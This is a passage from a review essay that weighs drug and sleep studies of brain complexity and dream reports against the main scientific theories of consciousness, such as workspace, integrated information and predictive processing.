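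*TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports a similar contrast with psilocybin. On average, PCI was slightly but not significantly higher than after a placebo, wherever on the head the researchers applied the pulse. Other researchers had already found that LSD, psilocybin and low-dose ketamine increase the diversity of the brain's magnetic signals.

Farnes and colleagues suggest that PCI may reflect whether a brain can support consciousness, while signal diversity may reflect how varied the person's experience is at the time. Consistent with this, closing the eyes removes most of what a person sees and lowers signal diversity, but earlier studies of waking people found that it left PCI unchanged.

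Other explanations are possible. A psychedelic might make brain activity noisier, which would raise signal diversity but not PCI, because averaging over hundreds of pulses removes noise. It might also make brain regions behave more differently from one another while weakening the connections between them, so the two changes cancel out in PCI. With only ten volunteers, the researchers could also have missed a small change in PCI.

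The questionnaires give little support to the idea that signal diversity measures how rich an experience is. People who reported more complex imagery on ketamine tended to show a smaller rise in diversity with their eyes closed, though this correlation was not significant. The only significant correlation was between diversity and anxiety. Since Farnes and colleagues tested dozens of correlations, this one could easily be due to chance. Higher signal diversity on a psychedelic is therefore not good evidence that people are "more conscious" than usual, or even that they are experiencing more.

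### Psilocybin at rest, in meditation, with music and during a film

In *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* (2026), Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues varied what people saw and heard much more widely. They scanned 62 adults with no real experience of psychedelics, once sober and once after 19 milligrams of psilocybin. About 80 minutes after taking the drug, each person lay in an MRI scanner and rested, followed a guided meditation, listened to music and finally watched a silent film of moving clouds. They kept their eyes closed except during the film. About 150 minutes after the dose, they began the same four activities again during an EEG session, starting with the film.

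The researchers calculated how closely activity at each point on the cortex rose and fell with activity at the other points in the same hemisphere. When people were sober, this connectivity differed clearly between closing their eyes and watching the film. On psilocybin, the difference shrank by more than 66 per cent in every brain network and by 85 per cent in the visual network. With eyes closed, connectivity fell in sensory areas and rose in association areas, which combine information from different sources. The EEG showed a similar change. Alpha waves normally grow stronger when people close their eyes, but on psilocybin the difference between open and closed eyes was 48 per cent smaller.

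On psilocybin, the overall strength of the brain's connections became similar with eyes open and eyes closed, but the maps of where they were strong or weak still differed. The similarity in overall strength therefore doesn't show that closing the eyes makes little difference to the brain.

The activities even became easier to tell apart on psilocybin when the researchers followed the scans from moment to moment. A machine-learning program turned each snapshot of 332 brain regions into a point in a three-dimensional space, with similar snapshots close together. A second program used each point's position to identify whether the person was resting, meditating, listening to music or watching the film. In six people whom the researchers examined more closely, it was right about 62 per cent of the time when they were sober and 98 per cent on psilocybin.

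Stoliker and colleagues call this closer match between brain activity and what the person is doing "context alignment". They tested it in the 54 people who had usable scans from all four activities. The program was more accurate for people who later scored higher on the Mystical Experience Questionnaire (correlation 0.64). Accuracy was most strongly related to pleasant feelings of losing the self or its boundaries, less strongly to visions, and not to anxiety. One participant described melding with "the MRI machine, floor, walls, air". Another felt nothing until after the MRI session, and that person's scans on psilocybin looked like the sober ones.

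Psilocybin lowered a simpler measure of how far the brain divides into separate networks, but this measure did not predict individual questionnaire scores. A drug can therefore have a clear average effect on the brain that is of little use for predicting who will have a strong experience.

The study had no placebo, and both the participants and the people who analysed the data knew when psilocybin had been given. Expectation could have affected the questionnaires, though it is harder to see how it could have produced the connectivity results. Participants completed the questionnaires about 320 minutes after the dose, roughly four hours after the MRI scans began. One set of answers covered the whole day, so an experience after leaving the scanner could have raised someone's score. Such errors would usually weaken a correlation rather than create one, but they mean that the study can't link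 brain activity at a particular moment to self-loss at that moment.

The order of the activities is a more serious problem. Rest always came first and the film always last. If psilocybin's effect changed over the half-hour or so of scanning, the program could have separated the activities partly by when they took place. This would have been easiest in the people who reacted most strongly to the drug. Stoliker and colleagues answer that the sober scans followed the same order without separating so clearly, but sober people have no changing drug effect, so this doesn't rule out the problem. They also note that the points for rest were already tightly grouped, before the order of activities could have had an effect. This is a better answer, but the program was trained on all four activities together, so the position of the resting points also depended on data from the later activities. Putting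 the activities in random order, or repeating the rest period at the end, would be a good test.

In the EEG session, psilocybin increased signal diversity more with eyes closed than during the film. Stoliker and colleagues compare this with earlier work on LSD, in which outside stimulation also reduced signal diversity. The comparison needs care because they measured each change from the same activity when sober, and opening the eyes already raises signal diversity in sober people. The film may therefore have left less room for the drug to raise it further. Farnes and colleagues also tested a drug with eyes open and closed, and found no significant difference in its effect between the two, but they had only ten volunteers.

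If a psychedelic changes signal diversity more when there is little to see, researchers who test people only in the dark will find a larger effect than researchers who show them a film.

### Separating experience from connection

*Disentangling Disconnection and Unconsciousness* (Casey, 2023) compares people who did and did not report experiences on the same drug. Twenty volunteers received dexmedetomidine, six received propofol and 15 slept without a drug. The researchers left them undisturbed for 2 to 10 minutes on a drug, or 20 to 40 minutes during sleep. They then called each volunteer's name and asked whether the volunteer had just been experiencing anything and, if so, whether the experience included their surroundings.

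Two researchers classified each answer as connected consciousness, disconnected consciousness or no experience, and kept only the answers they agreed on. They left out attempts in which the person could not be roused, rather than assume that the person had been unconscious. This left 606 of 704 attempted awakenings. The researchers could not include ketamine because they could not wake unresponsive people on it for an interview.

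The researchers compared the answers with the last 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening. Their main test used slow delta waves at the back of the head, because earlier sleep research had linked activity there to dreaming. They defined accuracy as how often a measure correctly ranked a random pair of recordings, one from before a report of disconnected experience and one from before a report of none. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Delta waves ranked pairs correctly 61 per cent of the time on dexmedetomidine and 51 per cent on propofol and in sleep, which is little better than guessing.

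A computer program trained on the dexmedetomidine recordings did better. When the researchers tested it on recordings from propofol and sleep, it scored 74 per cent at telling connected from disconnected consciousness, but only 62 per cent at telling disconnected consciousness from no experience. When people lost their connection to their surroundings, activity changed over much of the cortex and at many frequencies. The difference between disconnected consciousness and no experience was much narrower, and lay mainly in the front and rear of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Fast activity there was weaker relative to slow activity when people reported no experience.

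Differences in the cingulate cortex may not be specific to having an experience. Scheinin and colleagues also found differences there, in the thalamus and in the angular gyri when they compared responsive and unresponsive people on a constant dose. Most of their unresponsive volunteers reported experiences, so that comparison was largely between connected and disconnected consciousness.

Casey and colleagues then tested ten EEG markers that earlier researchers had proposed as signs of consciousness, mostly in studies that treated unresponsive people as unconscious. The markers included Lempel-Ziv complexity, the strength of alpha waves and several measures of how parts of the brain interact. None tracked consciousness alone. Every marker that differed between people with and without an experience also differed between connected and disconnected consciousness, and several differed only between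 the connected and disconnected states.

Two markers, permutation entropy and the spectral exponent, were lower when people reported no experience than when they reported a disconnected one, on both drugs and in sleep. Permutation entropy measures how unpredictable a signal's ups and downs are, and the spectral exponent describes how the signal's strength changes from slow to fast frequencies. A third marker, which measures how well activity at the front of the head predicts later activity at the back, fell in all three conditions when people lost touch with their surroundings. A monitor based on this third marker could show that a patient no longer notices the operating theatre, but not whether the patient is dreaming.

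All of this depends on the reports being right. Casey acknowledges that some may be wrong, but argues that errors would only add noise and hide real differences. That is true if the errors are random, but they may not be. If slow activity in the cingulate cortex makes people forget their dreams, the "no experience" group will contain many forgotten dreams, nearly all from brains with a lot of slow activity there. The researchers would then have mistaken a marker of memory for a marker of consciousness.

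### Dreams on propofol when complexity is low

Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, made the comparison missing from Sarasso's experiment. They gave 20 volunteers enough propofol that only a loud call and a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle would rouse them, and woke each of them as many as three times during the infusion. They used a quicker version of PCI that measures how much more often brain activity switches between states after a pulse than before it.

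Both measures fell when the volunteers went from waking to sedation. PCI, which has a different scale in this version, dropped from 54 to 22. Lempel-Ziv complexity dropped from 0.325 to 0.309 when the volunteers closed their eyes while awake, then to 0.274 under propofol. The drop from closing their eyes was nearly half as large as the one propofol caused.

People reported an experience after 24 of the 52 awakenings, reported none after five, and gave no clear answer after 23. Neither measure differed significantly between people who reported an experience and people who reported none. Average PCI was lower when people reported an experience (22) than when they reported none (27). Lempel-Ziv complexity was slightly higher when they reported one (0.278 compared with 0.270).

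With only five reports of no experience, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The timing of the measurements may also have hidden one. Each PCI value came from several minutes of pulses that ended a minute before the awakening, so a dream in the last few seconds would not have affected it. The Lempel-Ziv recordings continued until the awakening, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

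Most people who could give a clear answer reported an experience even though their brain complexity was low, which is the more informative result. Some of these reports may have been false, since propofol can make people talkative as well as forgetful. In tests after the awakenings, the volunteers could repeat five words and rarely made up answers when asked which countries some invented cities were in. This makes widespread confabulation less likely, although someone can pass such tests and still be wrong about a dream.

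Bajwa and colleagues consider several explanations. Low complexity might accompany an experience that is faint or lacks detail, or dreams that come and go. The measures may also be too crude to detect the kind of complexity that matters. They conclude that, whichever explanation is right, researchers should not call a state unconscious just because complexity is low.

### Whether a brain measure can correct a report

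There is a logical difficulty in using any of these measures to check what people say:

1. Researchers trust a measure because it is high when people report experiences and low when they don't.
2. The case for the measure is therefore only as strong as the case for those reports.
3. So the measure can't provide independent proof that the reports are true.

For example, Sarasso and colleagues treat the high PCI under ketamine as evidence that the volunteers were conscious while unresponsive. But if reports of ketamine dreams are also part of the evidence that PCI detects consciousness, the same reports are counted twice.

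The usual reply is that a measure can become more reliable than any single report used to develop it. Early thermometers had to match roughly what people felt as hot and cold. Once thermometers also agreed with one another and gave consistent readings when water froze and boiled, people could trust them over a hand that had just been in snow. Researchers could trust a brain measure in the same way if it matched reports across different drugs, sleep and brain injury, because reports go wrong for different reasons in each.

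There is much agreement of this kind. *Consciousness and complexity* reviews 182 studies that used measures of complexity or related properties. Boly regards PCI as a reliable sign of whether consciousness is present, in healthy and injured brains alike, and mentions that hospitals are testing it on unresponsive patients. PCI is high in waking people, in REM sleep, under ketamine and in people with locked-in syndrome. A mistake about ketamine dreams could not explain why PCI is high in the other three cases.

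The agreement between PCI and reports is better evidence that high values indicate consciousness than that low values indicate unconsciousness. Researchers have found low values in deep sleep, coma and most kinds of anaesthesia, but people also remember little from these states or cannot report at all. PCI would show much the same pattern if it reflected the ability to form memories rather than consciousness. Waking people with high values can also say at the time that they are conscious, while nobody can report being unconscious as it happens.

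Experiments on animals can't fill this gap. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) found that rats' brain responses to electrical pulses were much simpler under propofol and sevoflurane than when the rats were awake. This shows that the drugs affect rats and people similarly. But rats can't report anything, so we can conclude that they were unconscious only from the human evidence.

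Complexity and consciousness also do not always seem to match. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* describes how researchers produced a mismatch between the two by stimulating the prefrontal and parietal cortex with a drug that imitates the transmitter acetylcholine. Maschke, Duclos and Blain-Moraes (2022), in *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels*, note that several supposed markers of unconsciousness, including low complexity, can appear in other states.

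A patient who wakes from propofol and reports nothing is a good test of the reply. In the earlier hypothetical case, where people on a drug report half of their experiences, the lack of a report lowered a researcher's confidence that someone had an experience from 50 to 34 per cent. Suppose the researcher also has a PCI reading, and that PCI is high in 90 per cent of people who are having an experience and low in 90 per cent of those who aren't.

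| PCI reading | If PCI is right 90 per cent of the time | If PCI on propofol is equally likely to be low with or without a dream |
|---|---|---|
| High | 83% | 34% |
| Low | 6% | 34% |

If PCI is as accurate as the middle column assumes, a high reading in a patient who reports nothing would make it likely that the patient had an experience and forgot it, while a low reading would nearly rule one out. Sarasso's results suggest this accuracy across drugs, but Bajwa's are closer to the last column, where the reading adds no information. To choose between the columns, we have to decide whether the volunteers who reported dreams at low complexity really had them, and we can't use PCI to decide that without assuming that it works on propofol. Agreement between PCI and reports in other states can therefore justify some trust in PCI, but it can't yet show that propofol patients who report nothing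 had no experience.

Delivering pulses closer to the awakening might help. Bajwa and colleagues describe a sleep study in which Nieminen's team examined the brain's responses to pulses just before each awakening. When people reported no experience, the response included a larger negative wave and its regular part ended sooner. Responses to earlier pulses showed no such difference. Nobody has yet made a good comparison of this kind on propofol, which would need pulses right up to the awakening and many more than five reports of no experience.

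## What the reports imply for the main scientific theories

Nobody can yet show that a propofol patient who reports nothing had no experience, so tests of theories have to rely mostly on people who do report one. The most useful reports come from people who were cut off from their surroundings at the time, because theories differ over what a brain needs for experience when it gets little input from outside.

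### Whether experience needs the senses

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that seeing is something people do, not a picture that forms in the brain. Someone who sees a cup knows, without thinking about it, how its appearance will change if they lean sideways or pick it up. On this sensorimotor view, seeing means using this practical knowledge while exploring the world. If all experience worked this way, a person who was neither exploring nor receiving sensory input would experience nothing.

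The idea that experience depends on the senses can mean at least three things:

- **Present input:** people have experiences only while they are taking in their surroundings or acting on them.
- **Past input:** people have experiences only if their senses have supplied something at some point in their lives.
- **Capacity:** people have experiences only if they are able to sense, or have a related ability such as visual imagery, even if they aren't using it.

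Dreams disconnected from the surroundings challenge only the claim that consciousness requires present sensory input. Some volunteers reported such dreams after ketamine, and others did when researchers woke them during a steady infusion of a different drug. Ordinary dreams already count against the claim, so these reports confirm a known problem.

The reports don't show that people can have experiences without any signals from the senses. A person in a flotation tank can still feel their heartbeat and breathing, and neurons deep in the brain can respond to the meaning of words under propofol. The dreams count against the claim that experience requires engaging with the world, since a person can dream of being at a party while lying on an operating table.

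A defender of the sensorimotor view could reply that dreamers use skills they learned while awake. Someone who walks through a house in a dream expects the view to change with each step. This reply is plausible, but it replaces the claim about present input with one about past input or capacity. A defender could also say that dreams are less stable than perception because nothing outside holds them steady, but an unstable dream is still an experience. The safest reply is that the sensorimotor view explains perception but not every kind of experience, in which case dreams aren't evidence against it.

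The drug studies can hardly test the past-input claim, because all the volunteers had years of sensory experience. None of the five early-blind LSD users had visions, which suggests that *visual* experience depends on past sight. But these users had always been able to hear and touch, so their reports can't show whether a person needs past input to have any experience.

The reports are also consistent with the capacity claim. People on ketamine still have a brain capable of sight and hearing, and they see and hear again when the drug wears off. Some blind people had visions on LSD after surgeons had removed their eyes, so the necessary capacity can't include a working eye. It could still include a visual cortex shaped by earlier sight.

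### Thinkers without senses

No human is known to have lacked every sense from birth, including the sense of their own body. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2024) therefore uses imaginary cases. His argument is about thought, but it also bears on experience because he supposes that the thinkers he imagines are conscious.

He begins with the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna's floating man, who comes into existence fully grown, suspended in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. The example doesn't quite remove the senses, because the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he might feel his body from within.

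Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. At first it thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems contradictory. Chalmers holds that anything we can conceive of in this way is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise.

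Chalmers considers several such reasons. Perhaps all concepts are built from sensory experience, or all thinking depends on the environment, on tools, on the body or on movement. In each case he finds it plausible that some thinking depends on these things, but not that all of it does. The claim about movement is closest to the sensorimotor view. He allows that arithmetic may require mental action, but doubts that it requires the ability to move a body.

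A pure thinker could also think "I think, therefore I am" and speculate about what causes its thoughts, but it could not fully grasp what "red", "painful" or "loud" mean. Chalmers applies the argument to large language models and concludes that lacking senses would not by itself stop them from thinking or understanding. He doesn't argue that they actually think or understand.

The most doubtful step is the one from what we can conceive to what is possible. In 1700, someone could have imagined water without hydrogen and noticed no contradiction, because nobody knew what water was made of. Chalmers accepts that a similar discovery about thought could overturn his conclusion, though he sees no good candidate for one. He also thinks that a human born without any senses would probably never develop the ability to think. His argument is therefore about possible minds in general, and human minds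 could still need senses to develop.

Drug reports can't test this argument, since everyone who gave one has had senses. Also, in the emptiest experiences reported with 5-MeO-DMT, thought disappeared while something like whiteness or bliss remained, which is quite different from what a pure thinker would experience.

### Global neuronal workspace theory

According to workspace theory, a dreamer's brain should make the dream widely available to systems for memory, emotion and planning, while sounds in the room should fail to reach the workspace. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes how this could work in the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model inspired by the theory.

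In the model, many specialised processors compete to put a small piece of information on a "stage". The winner's information goes out to all the others. When the machine needs sleep, a sleep processor takes over the stage and blocks the machine's inputs and outputs. As the need for sleep falls, other processors can compete again. A "dream creator" offers an idea based on earlier activities or worries, other processors respond, and the exchange becomes the dream. Because no outside input checks the story, the machine doesn't notice contradictions and can dream that it is flying.

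The model shows that a workspace can produce dreams without outside input, but not whether human brains produce them this way. Under ketamine, a magnetic pulse sets off activity that moves between distant brain areas much as it does in waking people, so a brain in this state could probably broadcast a dream. But the researchers tracked the effect of their pulse, not the content of anyone's dream. Blum and Blum also mention research that found the same pattern of brain activity when people see a face and when they dream of one. This shows that the brain represents the dreamed face, but it could do so without broadcasting it.

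Propofol is a harder case for the theory. Bajwa's volunteers often reported experiences even though their PCI was low. In Casey's study, a measure of signalling from the front of the head to the back tracked people's connection to their surroundings but did not distinguish dreaming from having no experience. If dreams spread through the same long connections as conscious perceptions, we would expect such measures to be higher in dreamers than in people having no experience.

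Defenders can reasonably reply that Bajwa's last pulses came a minute before the awakening, and that a broadcast might be too brief or too local for scalp electrodes to detect. But the theory predicts less if it allows broadcasts to be more local. *Consciousness science* (2025), an overview of the field, calls it a major challenge for the theory to specify what counts as a global workspace. If a dream only has to reach memory and a few other systems, almost any dream people can report will count as broadcast.

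Reports also favour workspace theory whether or not it is true, because people can describe a dream only if it reached their memory and later the systems that control speech. If the brain also produces experiences that never become available to these systems, as some rival theories allow, no one will report them, however many patients researchers interview.

### Recurrent processing and higher-order theories

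Recurrent processing theory predicts that when someone dreams of a landscape, higher visual areas are sending signals back to lower ones, whether or not the front of the brain is involved. The theory fits the propofol dreams better than workspace theory does, because these loops within the visual cortex could continue when distant areas barely influence one another. However, none of the drug studies measured the loops just before a person reported a dream, so the theory has this advantage partly because its prediction hasn't been tested.

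Ketamine might provide a test of the theory that visual experience depends on feedback in the visual cortex. The drug blocks NMDA receptors, and if these are important for that feedback, a large dose should weaken it. Vivid visual dreams while recordings showed little feedback would then be strong evidence against the theory. If the recordings showed that feedback had survived, the dreams would be consistent with the theory.

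It is harder to test whether recurrent processing is enough for experience. If signals only travelled forward to the hippocampus in the patients who were played podcast stories under propofol, Victor Lamme would regard the processing as unconscious. If there were also loops in the auditory cortex, he would have to accept that the patients experienced the stories and forgot them. Recordings from several brain areas could reveal whether there were loops, but the patients' reports couldn't show whether he was right about the experience.

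In the original higher-order theory, by the philosopher David Rosenthal, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought that they are in that state. Higher-order theories predict that when a person dreams of a landscape, their brain also represents them as seeing one. This does not require open eyes or sensory input from the surroundings.

Rosenthal's version can accommodate reports of ego dissolution, even though a person with no sense of self would apparently have no thoughts about what *they* are experiencing. As *Consciousness science* explains, the higher-order thought need not itself be conscious, so someone on 5-MeO-DMT could have the unconscious thought "I am seeing white" and sincerely report that there was no "I". But this also means that people can't tell us whether they had the higher-order thought the theory requires.

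Brain recordings could help if theorists agreed where to look for the monitoring. Many place it in the prefrontal cortex. Casey found the main difference between dreaming and no experience in the front and rear of the cingulate cortex, so theorists who emphasise the front of the brain and those who emphasise the rear can each cite part of the result. Applying Fleming's proposed test to dreams would be clearer. Researchers would disrupt a monitoring area that a theorist had named in advance and see whether people still reported dreaming.

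### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, a physical system can have experiences without receiving input, using memory or doing anything. Even silent neurons can contribute to experience if they could have fired. Dreams in unresponsive people are therefore unsurprising if the theory is right.

Integrated information theory also allows awareness with almost no content. In the workspace model of Blum and Blum, by contrast, a machine with an empty message on its stage is unconscious or barely conscious. A trustworthy report of completely empty awareness would therefore favour integrated information theory over that model. But few people in the 5-MeO-DMT study described anything close, and a workspace could broadcast whiteness or bliss as content. Integrated information theory also only allows such states, and nobody used it to predict that this drug would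 produce them.

Supporters of integrated information theory often cite the high perturbational complexity index (PCI) of people who dream on ketamine. But the theory's own measure is Φ, which is different from PCI. To calculate Φ, a researcher would need to know how every part of the system affects the others and compare what is lost when the system is divided in different ways. There are 511 ways to divide ten parts into two groups. With 100 parts there are about 6 × 10²⁹, and the brain has billions of neurons.

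The review *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* argues that the success of complexity measures can't corroborate integrated information theory, because the theory claims much more and other theories can explain the same results. By the same reasoning, dreams at low PCI on propofol needn't count against the theory, since a small region at the back of the cortex might have a high Φ while PCI was low. But if PCI is close enough to Φ for the ketamine dreams to support the theory, the propofol dreams should count against it.

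### Predictive processing and the strength of beliefs

On predictive accounts, what people experience is a compromise between what the brain expects and what the senses supply. Each has a weight, called its precision, which reflects how reliable the brain takes it to be. In a simple case:

estimate = (*w*ₑ × expectation + *w*ₛ × evidence) / (*w*ₑ + *w*ₛ)

Suppose a person looks at a stain on a wall, and their experience is rated from 0 for a plain stain to 10 for a clear face. The brain expects 8 and the eyes supply 2. If the two have equal weight, the experience is rated 5. If a drug halves the weight of the expectation, the rating falls to 4, closer to the real stain. If the drug instead doubles that weight, the rating rises to 6.

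Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston proposed in 2019 that psychedelics reduce the weight the brain gives to its expectations, especially abstract ones such as beliefs about oneself. They call this Relaxed Beliefs Under Psychedelics, or REBUS. On their account, the drugs stimulate serotonin 2A receptors, which overexcites the cells thought to carry expectations and stops groups of these cells from firing in step. Signals from lower levels of the brain's processing hierarchy then have more influence.

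Safron, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *On the varieties of conscious experiences*, object that relaxing beliefs alone should make perception more accurate, whereas people on psychedelics see faces in random patterns and find meaning in coincidences. They propose that the drugs can also strengthen beliefs, mainly at a middle level where the brain assembles shapes and objects. Relaxation would dominate when a dose activates the receptors very strongly. A person could then see vivid figures while losing their usual beliefs about who they are. They compare psychedelic experiences to waking dreams, because strong expectations may also shield what people imagine from conflicting evidence.

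The relaxed-beliefs proposal can also explain hallucinations. If the brain no longer has firm expectations, it may treat random fluctuations as meaningful. The false faces would then come from noise that the brain usually ignores. The fact that people hallucinate therefore doesn't show which proposal is right.

Sensory deprivation might help show whether a psychedelic weakens or strengthens the brain's expectations. In the dark, sensory evidence has almost no weight, so the brain's estimate stays close to what it expected whether the drug halves the weight of the expectation or doubles it. But the weaker the expectation, the more easily random brain activity can shift the estimate. Weak expectations should therefore produce visions that are unstable and hard to predict, while strong ones should produce visions that resemble what the person expected. Researchers could test this by showing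 volunteers distinctive pictures, giving them a psychedelic or a placebo, blindfolding them, and having independent judges compare the visions they describe with the pictures.

The evidence that LSD makes people more suggestible fits either proposal. The drug might strengthen the expectation that a suggestion creates, or weaken the beliefs that would normally counteract it. Safron and colleagues combine both effects in one framework, which is sensible if the drug's effect differs between doses and brain systems. But a framework that allows beliefs to become stronger or weaker can explain almost any result afterwards. To test it, researchers would have to predict which beliefs will strengthen and which will weaken at a given dose.

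Measuring beliefs in the brain is also difficult. Shinozuka points out in *Psychedelics Disrupt the Functional Hierarchy of the Human Brain* that no robust model connects the weight of a belief to what a scanner records. Shinozuka analysed magnetic recordings of brain activity from people on LSD. The drug reduced the asymmetry between sending and receiving signals, and it made the network's division into higher and lower levels less clear. These results support the idea that LSD flattens the brain's hierarchy, but they don't show that any belief became weaker.

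A related theory holds that richer experiences go with higher entropy, meaning more varied and less predictable brain activity. Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2026) identify a problem for this theory in *The Complex Brain Hypothesis*. Entropy rises on LSD and psilocybin, but it also rises in some meditators who report almost contentless awareness, and there are tentative signs that it rises on 5-MeO-DMT. Similar changes in the brain can therefore accompany both rich and nearly empty experiences.

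Mago and colleagues suggest that richness depends instead on how far incoming signals change the brain's beliefs. They call this complexity, but it isn't the complexity that PCI or Lempel-Ziv compression measures. If *p* is the probability the brain gives to each possible cause beforehand and *q* the probability afterwards, then

complexity = sum of *q* × log₂(*q*/*p*) over the possible causes.

If the brain treats two causes as equally likely, it starts with maximum uncertainty. On LSD, incoming signals might shift the probabilities to 90 and 10 per cent, which gives a complexity of about 0.53 bits. On 5-MeO-DMT, the brain might give the signals so little weight that the probabilities stay at 50 per cent each, which gives a complexity of zero. Expectations are equally loose in both cases, but they turn into definite content only on LSD.

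But people on psychedelics also see a great deal with their eyes closed, when they get little visual input from outside, so the signals would have to come from spontaneous activity in the visual system. Krill's study of blind volunteers gives this some support, because only those who already saw spots, flickers or colours had visions on LSD.

Mago and colleagues expect the brain to be easily disturbed in the rich state and to resist disturbance in the nearly empty one. Researchers could test this by applying magnetic pulses to the brain in both states. They would still need evidence that the brain calculates anything like these probabilities. Predictive accounts are useful for suggesting why an experience has the content it does, but much less useful for explaining why there is an experience at all.

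### Whether consciousness has levels

Many researchers treat consciousness as something a person can have more or less of. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* describes a useful one-dimensional scale with coma and propofol anaesthesia at the bottom and wakefulness and REM sleep at the top. The rise in signal diversity on psychedelics and low doses of ketamine extended the scale upwards.

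Bayne and Carter (2018), in *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, argue that conscious states differ along several dimensions and cannot be ranked on a single scale. They reviewed laboratory findings on how LSD and psilocybin affect perception, thinking and the experience of unity. The drugs enhanced some aspects of consciousness but seriously impaired many of the abilities that usually go with it. For example, someone may find colours more intense than ever but be unable to concentrate on a simple task. Bayne and Carter conclude that psychedelic states are not "higher" than ordinary wakefulness.

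Interviewed in *The Dimensions of Consciousness*, Carter and Preller (2020) say that some readers were angry because they took the paper to mean that psychedelic states are lower. Carter replies that whether a state is higher or lower is the wrong question, since consciousness isn't a single thing that goes up or down. She also doubts that any state could be higher in every respect. People turn off music when they need to concentrate, so richer sensation may interfere with thought.

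Fortier-Davy and Millière, in *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*, support the general approach but question whether there is one psychedelic state to assess. At 25 to 75 micrograms of LSD, the world typically seems strange but looks undistorted. At 75 to 150 micrograms, real objects start to change shape, and above that, people may see things that aren't there. One person who took about 500 micrograms reported being barely able to see. A drug can therefore enrich perception at one dose and impoverish it at another. This variety is another reason to doubt a single scale, but it also means Bayne and Carter's profile won't fit every trip.

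Their other objection concerns whether the dimensions can be combined into one score. If perception and thinking are as unrelated as a person's wealth and blood pressure, even a state that scored higher on both would not be higher overall. But consciousness does have degrees if we can combine them, as we might combine happiness and mental health into a score for well-being.

A position between these two is that perception and thinking might both contribute to how conscious someone is, with no correct way to weight one against the other. If a drug raised perception by 3 points and lowered thinking by 2, the total would rise by 1 with equal weights but fall by 1 if thinking counted double. A drug that raised both would raise the total whatever the weights. Some states would then be higher than others, but the psychedelic state would have no definite place above or below wakefulness, which is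 enough for Bayne and Carter's conclusion.

A more serious limitation is that most of their evidence concerns abilities rather than experience. McKilliam, in *What is a global state of consciousness?*, argues that a global state, such as being awake or sedated, is a set of capacities related to consciousness that are available at the time, rather than an experience. If so, the mixed effects of psychedelics show that these capacities don't rise and fall together, but experience itself could still come in degrees.

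Bayne and Carter's evidence counts strongly against using PCI or signal diversity as a complete description of someone's state, but only weakly against Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. Φ is a single number, which seems to conflict with the view that no single number can rank conscious states. But a supporter of the theory can say that Φ measures only how much consciousness there is, and that the system's detailed causal structure determines what the experience is like. They can add that poor concentration on LSD is a failure of function, which the theory separates from experience.

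Workspace theory can't separate function from experience so easily, because it defines conscious information by its availability for other uses. Bayne and Carter consider the theory too simple to explain psychedelic states. Blum and Blum agree that these are different states of consciousness, not different levels of it, but reply that a simple workspace can explain a good deal. In their model, a meditation processor can learn to dominate the workspace and quieten the other processors. The processor that labels what belongs to the machine then has less influence, and the boundary between self and world weakens. They suggest that psychedelics produce a similar loss of communication between processors.

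This might explain ego dissolution, but it doesn't explain the mixture of gains and losses that Bayne and Carter describe. It relies on reduced connectivity, whereas Stoliker's team found that psilocybin also increased connectivity in some areas. A better reply might be that psychedelics let too much onto the stage. More sights and sounds would become conscious, but none would stay long enough for the person to finish a sum. Blum and Blum could test whether their model behaves this way by making its competition less selective.

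### Why most findings fit several theories

Every theory here except the claim about present input locates what matters for consciousness inside the brain. A dream in someone cut off from the world would be unsurprising if any of these other theories were true, so it does little to help us choose among them. Suppose a finding has a 90 per cent chance of occurring if workspace theory is true and an 80 per cent chance if integrated information theory is true. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely should then become only 53 per cent confident in workspace theory. If the second chance were 10 per cent instead, their confidence should rise to 90 per cent.

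Few experiments look for findings of the second kind. *Consciousness science* cites a survey of experiments on theories of consciousness, which found that 35 per cent were designed in advance to test a theory's predictions, only 7 per cent tested more than one theory, and only 15 per cent ended up challenging a theory. The drug studies also usually measure something that several theories associate with consciousness, such as complexity, rather than the feature on which those theories disagree.

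| Theory or claim | Prediction for a person cut off from input | Most relevant reports | Weakest step in the inference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present input or engagement | No experience | Dreams during a steady infusion | Dating the dream to the time of disconnection | Very probably false of experience in general; may hold for perception |
| Past input | Experience only in people who have sensed before | No visions in early-blind LSD users | Generalising from sight to all the senses | Plausible for vision, otherwise untested |
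| Capacity for input | Experience is possible if the brain can still sense or imagine | LSD visions in people without eyes | Deciding what counts as a capacity | Not threatened |
| Global neuronal workspace | The brain broadcasts the dream widely | Propofol dreams when PCI is low | Inferring from PCI that there was no broadcast | Under some pressure |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback continues in the sensory cortex | Visual dreams on ketamine and propofol | Assuming feedback that nobody measured | Fits, but hardly tested |
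| Higher-order theories | The brain represents its own dream | Loss of self on 5-MeO-DMT | Inferring that unconscious monitoring was absent | Little evidence either way |
| Integrated information | Φ is high, whatever the input | Ketamine dreams; nearly empty awareness | Treating PCI as a measure of Φ | Compatible, with little specific support |
| Predictive processing | Expectations and internal noise shape experience | Visions in darkness; dreams that follow suggestions | Reading the strength of beliefs from brain activity | Useful for explaining content, not the presence of experience |

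## Whether the reports say anything about the nature of mind and matter

Most scientific theories of consciousness assume that experience depends on brain activity. Some people come away from a psychedelic trip convinced that it doesn't, and a few philosophers and scientists think that brain scans of people on these drugs support this view. The scans and the conviction should be assessed separately, because the conviction could be mistaken even if the scans were as puzzling as they first seemed.

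### Less brain activity, richer experience

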